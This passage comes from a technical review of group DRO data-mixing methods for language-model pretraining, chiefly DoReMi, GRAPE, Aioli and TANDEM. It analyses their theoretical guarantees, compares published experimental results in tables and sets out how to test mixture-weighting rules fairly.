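The left side is at least v, so the lowest achievable loss on λ̄ is at least v − g. The averaged weights are therefore close to the hardest mixture. Now train a fresh copy of the same model on λ̄ until it reaches the minimum, θ̂. Suppose that moving a distance r from θ̂ raises the λ̄-weighted loss by at least b·r²/2, and that no group's loss changes faster than G. Since θ̄ is within g of the minimum, it lies within √(2g/b) of θ̂, and

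max_k L_k(θ̂) ≤ v + g + G·√(2g/b).

Even when every assumption holds, discarding the robust model and retraining gives a weaker guarantee. With b = G = 1 and g = 0.01, the averaged model's worst-group loss is within 0.01 of the best possible, while the retrained model's is only within 0.15.

DoReMi does not satisfy those assumptions. Its step size η is 1, which is far too large for the proof. When losses lie between 0 and 1, the opponent contributes (log K)/(ηT) + η/8 to g in the proof, which is at least 0.125 for DoReMi, however long the run. For K = 22 groups and T = 200,000 steps, a step size of 0.011 minimises this contribution, reducing it to 0.003. The opponent also updates on clipped excess losses while the proxy model trains on unclipped ones, so the terms that cancel in the proof no longer cancel.

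The retrained model is also much larger than the proxy. Thudi and Maddison's theorem would justify transferring weights between model sizes, because it applies to any model that can represent every bounded function and is trained to the lowest loss. No language model trained on a fixed budget meets both conditions. For smaller models, the hardest mixture depends on the model, and Xie and colleagues found that a proxy with a billion parameters put most of its extra weight on OpenWebText instead of Pile-CC. They suggest that the space of weights may contain several local minima, and list the transfer of weights between model sizes as an open question.

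Dynamic batch loading, GRAPE and Cao and colleagues' rule return the model they train, which avoids the problem of transfer. But they return the last iterate, which the averaging proof does not cover. Cao and colleagues' theorem does cover the last iterate, for a model with a single neuron.

GRAPE has two theorems of its own. In one, the worst-task loss of the best model seen during the run is supposed to approach the lowest possible value. The stated conditions do not link the training sources to the target tasks, so a condition must be missing, because if the only source contains nothing useful for a task, no schedule of source weights can reach that minimum.

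A small example contradicts the other theorem, which is that the variance between task losses eventually falls at every step when the losses are smooth and strongly convex. Suppose two tasks have losses of 2 + θ²/2 and θ², and training moves θ from 1 towards 0 in small steps. Both losses fall throughout, but the gap between them grows from 1.5 towards 2.

### What a reference model promises

Plain group DRO aims for a low loss in every group. With excess losses, the aim becomes the smallest t for which

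L_k(θ) ≤ L_k(θ_ref) + t for every group k,

where θ_ref is the reference model. Słowik and Bottou point out that convex DRO can be written in this form, and the group weights are then the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints. A group whose constraint is slack gets no weight.

A small t means that no group does much worse than under the reference model, but that model may itself be poor, so the choice of reference matters a great deal. In the iterated version of DoReMi on the GLaM dataset, the weight on forums fell from 16% to 4% between the first and second rounds, and the weight on conversations rose from 10% to 22%.

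There is a more awkward consequence, which the DoReMi paper does not discuss. Suppose that the reference model has the same architecture as the proxy, as it does in DoReMi, and that it fully minimises the loss under the reference weights r. Then for every θ,

Σ_k r_k · (L_k(θ) − L_k(θ_ref)) ≥ 0,

so at least one group has an excess loss of zero or more. The reference model has an excess loss of exactly zero in every group, so it is already a solution, with t = 0. The opponent's best weights are r. Against any other λ, the learner can hold the excess to zero by choosing θ_ref, and can usually do better. Solved exactly, DoReMi's game returns the weights it started from.

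This holds in the coin example, where equal reference weights give a reference model that predicts p = 1/4. Any lower p raises the loss on B and any higher p raises the loss on A, so p = 1/4 minimises the worst excess loss, and the weights that support it are equal. The argument is the converse theorem of Słowik and Bottou applied to DoReMi, and it holds without convexity if the reference model is at a global minimum.

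Clipping removes even this answer because it makes every mixture an optimal choice for the opponent. Clipped excess losses cannot be negative, and the reference model's are zero in every group whatever λ is.

Yet DoReMi raised Pile-CC's weight from 11% to 61%. That increase must come from factors the exact theory leaves out, such as unfinished training, large steps and noisy batches. The averaged weights seem to reflect where a partly trained model lags behind a fully trained one. This fits Xie and colleagues' observation that the weights change mostly early in the run.

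The proxy results also show that training does not solve the game. The baseline model at each size follows the same recipe as the reference model, so a proxy that solved the game should roughly match or beat its baseline in every domain, apart from sampling error. Xie and colleagues report that the proxy with 280 million parameters beat its baseline in 19 of 22 domains, while the one with a billion parameters beat its baseline in none. They attribute this to the difference between reweighting losses and resampling data.

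### Weights as a training budget

By the same argument, no model of the same kind can beat a fully trained reference in every group, because it would then have a lower loss under the reference weights. But the 8-billion-parameter model trained on DoReMi's weights beat its baseline in all 22 domains of the Pile. The baseline must therefore have stopped well short of its minimum, and the new weights made better use of a limited amount of training.

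In pretraining, the weights λ are probably best understood as dividing a fixed number of tokens, N, among the domains. A run that uses most of its text only once can draw fresh examples in any proportions, so changing λ does not reduce the effective sample size.

A simple model shows how the worst-case goal spends such a budget. As in the power law that Rolf and colleagues fitted, suppose that the loss on domain k exceeds its floor by a_k·(λ_k·N)^(−p), and ignore anything that one domain teaches about another. The lowest average loss comes from λ_k proportional to a_k^(1/(1+p)), and the lowest worst excess from λ_k proportional to a_k^(1/p). With two domains, a_1 = 1, a_2 = 2, p = 0.5 and N = 1:

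| Goal | Share of the harder domain | Excess, easier domain | Excess, harder domain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.12 |
| Lowest average | 0.61 | 1.61 | 2.55 | 2.08 |
| Lowest worst excess | 0.80 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

The worst-case allocation becomes more extreme as the learning curve flattens. With p = 0.25, it gives the harder domain 94% of the tokens, compared with 64% under the average-loss allocation. A rule that prioritises the worst domain can therefore use most of a run for small gains there, even with unlimited text.

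*TANDEM* (2026), which chooses weights by their effect on validation loss, proves that equal weights are a valid solution if training and validation losses agree in every domain, as they would with plentiful data. This holds because the method's objective is the sum of the domains' validation losses, and equal weights minimise that sum. With a different target mixture, the same argument would give that mixture as the weights, so weighting can still matter when data are plentiful. The proposition also assumes that training reaches its minimum. In the table above, equal weights are not quite the best choice even for the equally weighted average, because the budget runs out before training reaches that minimum.

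The budget reading fails when a domain is small enough that training repeats its documents. DoReMi's runs on the Pile used up to 105 billion tokens. At about four bytes per token, the Pile's 800 gigabytes hold roughly 200 billion tokens, so a run of that length would cover about half of a domain kept at its default share. DoReMi raised YouTube subtitles from 0.42% to 5.02% of the mixture and philosophy papers from 0.27% to 2.74%. By this rough count, the main model trained on the subtitles about six times and the papers about five times. For those domains, the number of distinct documents matters again, and so does the skewness term in the bound.

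*TANDEM* also argues that reweighting is most useful in small domains and in fine-tuning, where training passes over the same data several times. Instead of using a fixed reference model as DoReMi does, it repeatedly copies the current model, trains the copy for a few steps with additional validation data, and raises the weight of the domains whose loss falls most. This tracks the state of training better, but it may overestimate the benefit of reweighting, because the measured gain comes from new text, while raising the weight of a domain whose text has all been used only repeats old text.

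### Minimising the average instead

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, reinterpret DoReMi without any worst case. They start from the goal of minimising the average validation loss across domains, and assume that a round of training changes the losses according to a linear "mixing law":

next L_i = current L_i − b · Σ_j A_ij λ_j.

Here A_ij measures how much training on domain j lowers the loss on domain i, and b is a scale factor. An exponentiated-gradient step on the average loss multiplies λ_j by the exponential of η·Σ_i A_ij, the total benefit of domain j to all domains. DoReMi multiplies λ_j by exp(η·e_j), where e_j is the clipped excess loss. The two updates are the same if A_jj = e_j and every other entry of A is zero.

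Their summary table, their theorem and the statement of their proposition about DoReMi all give the diagonal entry as min{L_j − L_j(ref), 0}, but the proof has max, which is correct. Take one domain whose loss is 0.3 above the reference and another whose loss is 0.1 below it. With min, the entries are 0 and −0.1, so before renormalising the first weight stays the same and the second falls. DoReMi instead raises the first and leaves the second unchanged. The error may come from a change of sign, since −max{x, 0} equals min{−x, 0}.

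Chen and colleagues say that expressing DoReMi this way does not make its min-max problem the same as theirs. The equivalence also covers only the proxy's training, and it holds only on average because the proxy reweights losses instead of resampling text. Even so, it gives a reason to check whether extra weight on a domain lowers that domain's loss. A worst-case goal justifies extra weight on a lagging domain for as long as it lags, but the goal of a low average justifies it only if the domain's loss falls as a result. A domain with an unreachable reference loss would fail that test.

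The zeros in the matrix are a strong assumption, because they mean that computer code teaches a model nothing about technical forums. Chen and colleagues estimated the full matrix partway through training on arXiv papers and Stack Exchange posts:

| | Training on arXiv | Training on Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on arXiv loss | 0.249 | 0.058 |
| Effect on Stack Exchange loss | 0.025 | 0.224 |
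| Total | 0.274 | 0.282 |

The totals slightly favour Stack Exchange, because posts help with papers more than papers help with posts. Refitting the law with the off-diagonal entries forced to zero gave diagonal entries of 0.284 and 0.238, which favour arXiv. The totals differ by only 3% and come from one starting mixture, so they are weak evidence for preferring Stack Exchange. But the diagonal fit is clearly misleading about the size of arXiv's advantage.

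Dynamic batch loading and the rule of Cao and colleagues have the same limitation, since each group's weight responds only to that group's own loss. GRAPE avoids this by comparing the gradient of every source with the gradients of the target tasks. Its update has the same form as *Aioli*'s, with the task weights z setting how much each row counts.

Chen and colleagues also found that the better domain can change during training. For GitHub code and general web text, starting from an even mixture, the column total was higher for code at step 2,000 (0.135 against 0.098) and very slightly higher for web text at step 4,000 (0.017 against 0.016). DoReMi's averaged weights cannot adjust to such a change, but the online rules might.

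### Reasons to use them anyway

The rules can be useful without a guarantee. Tuning the weights on downstream tests may take thousands of training runs, and the weights may suit only those tests. DoReMi and dynamic batch loading need no downstream tests, and they adapt to the developer's text. Subtracting a reference loss is also a sensible way to avoid using training compute on text that is merely unpredictable. DoReMi's weights can help even if its theory does not hold. The billion-parameter proxy was worse than its baseline in every domain, but an ordinary model of the same size trained with the proxy's domain weights beat the baseline in 19 of 22 domains.

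The compute DoReMi needs depends on the size of the proxy model. *TANDEM* puts it at 7/3 of an ordinary training run of the small model, consistent with two training runs plus the reference model's forward passes. With a main model about 29 times larger, that comes to the 8% of the main model's training compute that Xie and colleagues report. A billion-parameter proxy would raise it to about 29%. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* calls DoReMi unstable because of the variance between batches, and computationally demanding because it often has to go through all the data before the weights settle. Xie and colleagues suggest stopping the search early and extrapolating the weights to save compute.

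## How group DRO mixtures perform in experiments

The theory does not settle whether a mixture chosen by group DRO trains a better language model, so the case for using these mixtures rests on experiments. Most tests report either accuracy on question sets or perplexity. Accuracy is usually measured after a prompt that contains one or a few solved examples (one-shot or five-shot). Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a loss of 1.64 is a perplexity of about 5.2, and lower perplexity is better.

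### DoReMi's own results

In 2023 Xie and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on about 105 billion tokens of the Pile. They compared the Pile's default weights with the weights that DoReMi found using proxy models of four sizes. Accuracy here is the average over five one-shot tests:

| Weights | Accuracy (%) | Average loss over 22 domains | Loss on the worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile defaults | 20.03 | 1.64 | 1.71 |
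| DoReMi, 70-million proxy | 21.11 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| DoReMi, 150-million proxy | 22.51 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| DoReMi, 280-million proxy | 26.56 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| DoReMi, 1-billion proxy | 22.35 | 1.54 | 1.58 |

People usually quote the result for the 280-million-parameter proxy. The model trained on its mixture gained 6.5 points over the baseline and reached the baseline's final accuracy 2.6 times as fast, after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Mixtures from the other three proxies gave gains of between 1.1 and 2.5 points, and those from the smallest and largest proxies did worse than the baseline on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

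The billion-parameter proxy did worse than an ordinary model of the same size (an average loss of 2.02 against 1.87). That may be why it produced weaker weights than the 280-million-parameter proxy, but random variation between runs could also explain part of the difference.

The choice of baseline probably matters more. The Pile's compilers set its default weights by judgement, giving 39% to arXiv, Stack Exchange and two collections of medical papers. The 280-million-parameter proxy cut that share to 3.5% and gave most of the mixture to the web text of Pile-CC. The billion-parameter proxy instead raised another web collection, OpenWebText2, from 12% to 33%. Both mixtures beat the defaults in all 22 domains. Several of the five tests consist of general-knowledge questions, which web text may cover better than specialised papers, so any mixture with more web text might have scored somewhat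 higher than the defaults.

Xie and colleagues did use equal weights as the baseline on a second dataset, GLaM. The first round of DoReMi gave an 8-billion-parameter model about the same accuracy as equal weights. DoReMi needed a second round to match a model trained on weights that other researchers had tuned on downstream tasks. Xie and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller because GLaM has only 8 domains.

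Another DoReMi experiment supports subtracting a reference loss. When the opponent compared raw losses instead of excess losses, it favoured the hardest text. A 280-million-parameter model trained on the resulting weights had an average loss of 2.62, compared with 2.32 for the default weights and 2.13 for DoReMi. Its loss on the worst domain, which the method is meant to reduce, was also higher than with the default weights, at 2.66 compared with 2.39.

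### How every domain can improve at once

Most surprisingly, loss fell even in domains whose weight dropped to almost nothing. The 280-million-parameter proxy model cut arXiv's share of the training data from 10.5% to 0.36%, yet the large model's loss on arXiv fell from 1.64 to 1.38.

Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains take few examples to learn, and that very random ones are close to an untrained model's uniform guesses. They illustrate this with three artificial domains that use the same three tokens. The first domain always produces the same token, the second produces the tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third produces them equally often. The learner estimates each domain's probabilities separately, starting from a weak assumption that all tokens are equally likely.

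By their formula for the expected squared error, 30 samples could be split in these two ways:

| Samples per domain | Error, predictable | Error, intermediate | Error, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0397 | 0.0551 |
| 11, 19, 0 | 0.0046 | 0.0224 | 0 |

The second split is better on every domain. The error on the random domain is zero only because the starting assumption happens to be exactly right for it, which is not true of an untrained language model and mathematics papers. For real text, learning that carries over from one domain to another is a more plausible explanation.

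The reported losses are also strangely uniform. Under the default weights, they lie between 1.58 and 1.71 in all 22 domains, which range from mathematics exercises to chat logs. Because the spread is so small, this experiment provides little evidence about whether DoReMi protects a domain that lags far behind the others.

### What happened when others used DoReMi's weights

Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, trained billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens of the Pile. DoReMi's published weights gave an average perplexity 0.7% worse than the default weights. The published weights came from a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) with a vocabulary of 256,000, whereas Albalak and colleagues used one with 50,000. After discussing this with DoReMi's developers, they obtained weights recomputed for the smaller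 tokenizer, which improved perplexity by 2.6%.

Nobody has explained why the tokenizer matters so much. Albalak and colleagues conclude that DoReMi's weights do not transfer well between models. Even the recomputed weights gave a much smaller gain than the original 8-billion-parameter experiment, where the average loss fell by 0.24, which lowers perplexity by about 21%.

Their own method, Online Data Mixing, did better still, with a final validation perplexity 4.8% lower than with the default weights and 2.4% lower than with the recomputed DoReMi weights. It gives more weight to domains with a high raw loss, which seems to contradict the finding that raw loss makes a poor guide. The formula suggests an explanation, since it makes loss affect the weights less as training goes on. It multiplies each domain's estimated loss by a factor that shrinks like one over the square root of the step number,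 and it spreads part of the weight equally over the domains. If all 22 domains start with about equal weights, a domain whose estimated loss is 1 higher than another's gets about 22% more weight at step 1,000, but only 3% more at step 100,000.

The method therefore drifts towards equal weights, and Albalak and colleagues report that its mixture ended up closer to equal than the defaults. They had no equal-weights baseline, so the experiment may show only that equal weights work better on the Pile than its defaults. The methods differ less clearly in accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of four-choice questions where guessing would get 25%. Accuracy was 27.5% with the defaults, 27.9% with the recomputed DoReMi weights and 28.4% with Online Data Mixing.

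Chen and colleagues did use equal weights as the baseline when they introduced *Aioli*. They ran DoReMi themselves with 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of text sources. The models were small and the runs short, from about 80 million tokens for two or three sources to 655 million for all seven. In one version, DoReMi's reference and proxy models each trained for as long as the final model. In the other, the two shared half of that number of steps. The table gives the average test perplexity:

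| Sources | Equal weights | DoReMi, full-length search | DoReMi, shortened search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, Stack Exchange | 16.5 | 16.2 | 16.5 | 16.1 |
| GitHub, C4 web text | 36.0 | 41.3 | 37.8 | 35.6 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.2 | 47.0 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| arXiv, books, Stack Exchange | 35.1 | 34.7 | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | 48.5 | 42.7 | 41.9 |
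| All seven | 26.4 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 26.9 |

With the full-length search, DoReMi beat equal weights in three of the six settings, by at most 1.9%. In the other three, the only ones that include computer code from GitHub, it was worse by up to 6.9 perplexity points, or 17%. Grid search, which tries ten fixed mixtures and keeps the best, beat DoReMi in five of the six settings, but it used ten extra training runs compared with DoReMi's two.

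As argued earlier, an exact solution to DoReMi's game returns the reference weights. Chen and colleagues trained the reference model on equal weights, so an exact solution would have matched the baseline in every setting. Both the gains and the losses must therefore come from whatever kept the proxy from solving the game exactly. A longer search did not reliably help, since it gave worse weights than the shortened one in three of the six settings.

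Two 2025 tests are closer to practical scale. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) grouped web text into 21 topic clusters and took models already trained on 10 trillion tokens through 40 billion more. With a billion-parameter model, DoReMi, using a 350-million-parameter proxy model, reached an average accuracy of 59.16% on six reasoning tests, compared with 57.93% for text drawn at random. The gain was also 1.2 points with a 350-million-parameter main model.

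CLIMB reached 60.41% with the larger model, but it had two advantages over DoReMi. It trained proxy models on 112 candidate mixtures, and it chose among mixtures by their scores on validation questions from three of the six tests.

In *SampleMix*, Xi, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They left out GitHub and rescaled DoReMi's weights for the remaining six sources to sum to one. These weights may differ from those DoReMi would produce if run on the six sources alone. DoReMi's average accuracy on eight tests was 46.40%, compared with 46.13% for the sources' natural proportions. It scored higher on four tests and lower on four. On one of the tests where it scored higher, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the difference was four correct answers out of 277.

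| Test | Model and training | Baseline | Where DoReMi's weights came from | DoReMi against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 8B, 105 billion tokens | Pile defaults | Their own 280-million proxy | 6.5 points more accurate |
| Albalak and colleagues | 1B, 50 billion tokens | Pile defaults | Published weights, then weights recomputed for the tokenizer | Perplexity 0.7% worse, then 2.6% better |
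| Chen and colleagues | 160M, up to 0.66 billion tokens | Equal weights | Their own runs, with a full-length search | Perplexity 0.5–1.9% better in three settings, 2.7–17% worse in three |
| Diao and colleagues | 350M and 1B, 40 billion further tokens | Random draws | A 350-million proxy | 1.2 points more accurate at both sizes |
| Xi and colleagues | 1B, 100 billion tokens | Natural proportions | Weights for seven sources, rescaled to six | 0.3 points more accurate |

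DoReMi usually helps a little in the larger tests, but no later test shows a gain close to the original one. Each of these papers, including DoReMi's own, reports that its new method performs best overall. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so a well-tuned DoReMi might do better than it did in the later tests.

### Protecting the slowest target task

The experiments on GRAPE come closest to isolating the benefit of a worst-case objective. Fan and colleagues compared it with DoGE, which also favours sources whose gradients help with the target tasks but counts every task equally, whereas GRAPE favours the tasks that are improving most slowly. GRAPE also divides each task's gradient by its loss, so the objective is not the only difference between the two methods. Both methods use validation data from the six target tasks, while equal weighting of the sources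 does not.

| | Average accuracy (%), 125M model | Lowest task accuracy (%), 125M model | Average accuracy (%), 0.7B model | Lowest task accuracy (%), 0.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40.89 | 23.12 | 48.11 | 28.07 |
| DoGE | 42.45 | 24.57 | 48.72 | 25.96 |
| GRAPE | 44.16 | 26.11 | 49.56 | 28.58 |

With the larger model, DoGE raised the average but lowered accuracy on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, from 28.57% to 25.96%. GRAPE kept it at 28.58% and had a higher average than DoGE. This is the pattern one would hope for from group DRO, although the lowest scores are near the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

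GRAPE's lead over equal weights fell from 3.3 points to 1.5 as the model grew and the training data increased from 1.6 billion to 7.8 billion tokens. Fan and colleagues also found that the benefits were less clear on a collection with seven broad sources than on one with 20 topic clusters. In a second experiment, they trained on six widely used languages and chose the mixture to help with eight others, such as Turkish and Danish. GRAPE had a lower loss than both DoGE and equal weights on all eight.

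### A direct test of a weight penalty

In 2026 Cao and colleagues tested their KL-penalised rule against dynamic batch loading, which they label DoReMi. They continued training Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a pruned model with 1.3 billion parameters, on up to 92.4 million tokens from six sources. That is less than a thousandth of the training in the original DoReMi experiment.

After 92.4 million tokens, average accuracy on 11 tests was 49.87% with the new rule and 48.91% with the baseline. About two thirds of that gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where accuracy rose from 56.39% to 63.64%. The average gain on the other ten tests was 0.34 points; five scores rose, four fell and one was unchanged.

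The BoolQ result is hard to interpret because about 62% of the correct answers are "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would beat the baseline, so the gain could come from the model answering "yes" more often rather than from better reading. The final checkpoint also shows the largest lead that Cao and colleagues report. The new rule was ahead at most of the checkpoints, by between 0.04 and 0.96 points.

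Even if the gain were reliable, the penalty might not have caused it, because the new rule also extrapolates the weights and the penalty does not appear in the printed code, as noted earlier. The comparison also did not include fixed weights, so both rules could be worse than leaving the mixture alone. Cao and colleagues describe the experiment as a preliminary exploration rather than comprehensive validation. It shows that the update runs inside a real training pipeline without obvious harm.

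### How to run a fair test

Suppose a team plans to train a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from seven sources and wants to know whether a penalised group DRO rule is worth using. It could compare five ways of setting the weights:

| Weights during training | What the comparison tells the team |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the sample proportions | Whether any reweighting helps |
| Fixed at equal weights | Whether the simplest reweighting is enough |
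| Group DRO without a penalty | What the worst-case rule adds |
| Group DRO with a penalty, otherwise identical | What the penalty adds |
| Fixed at the penalised run's average weights | Whether changing the weights during training matters |

If the rule also extrapolates its weights, the team needs a version with extrapolation and no penalty. The team should test the penalised version with at least two penalty strengths, because with only one it could not distinguish a useless penalty from a badly chosen strength. Before any of these runs, the team should use the short test described earlier to check that the code applies the penalty.

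With 280-million-parameter proxy models, DoReMi's search adds about 65% to the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model, but only 8% for an 8-billion-parameter model. If the smaller model trains on 100 billion tokens, a baseline with equal compute could train on about 165 billion. A team that reuses the weights for many models can spread the search compute over them, but the tokenizer result suggests that weights don't always carry over.

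A reliable comparison of mixtures needs several seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Suppose average accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so a lead of 0.96 points could easily be chance. For that lead to reach twice its standard error, a team would need three seeds per method. A lead of 0.27 points, such as DoReMi's over natural proportions in the SampleMix test, would need 28. Each seed has to repeat the search for weights as well as the main run, because the search is also random.

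The team should report the held-out loss of each domain, as well as the average and the worst. Group DRO is designed to lower the worst-domain loss, which an average can hide. It also matters whether the average is taken over perplexities or losses. If two domains have perplexities of 10 and 60, a 10% improvement in the first lowers the average perplexity by 0.5 and a 10% improvement in the second lowers it by 3, although both lower the average loss by the same amount. Losses per token are comparable only between models with the same tokenizer, but losses per byte of text are comparable across tokenizers.

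The domain with the highest raw loss may just have the noisiest text, so the team should also report each domain's loss relative to a baseline model. Question sets are another useful check if nobody used them to choose the weights or the penalty. If a method does use them this way, as GRAPE and CLIMB do, the fair comparison is with another method that had the same information.

Short runs can favour the wrong mixture for a full-length run. Xie and colleagues found that some domains had very high weights early in the proxy's training and lost them within 50,000 steps, so the best mixture for a smaller training budget could be very different. Short runs also hide the effects of repeating data. By the earlier estimate, DoReMi's full run on the Pile went through the YouTube subtitles about six times, whereas a trial run of 10 billion tokens with the same weights would repeat none of them. The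 trial could therefore show a benefit from the extra weight that disappears at full length.

If the team can do only a few full-length runs, small trials can still rule out bad candidates. The final comparison should test the chosen rule against equal weights and the sample proportions, using the intended model size, tokenizer and number of tokens.
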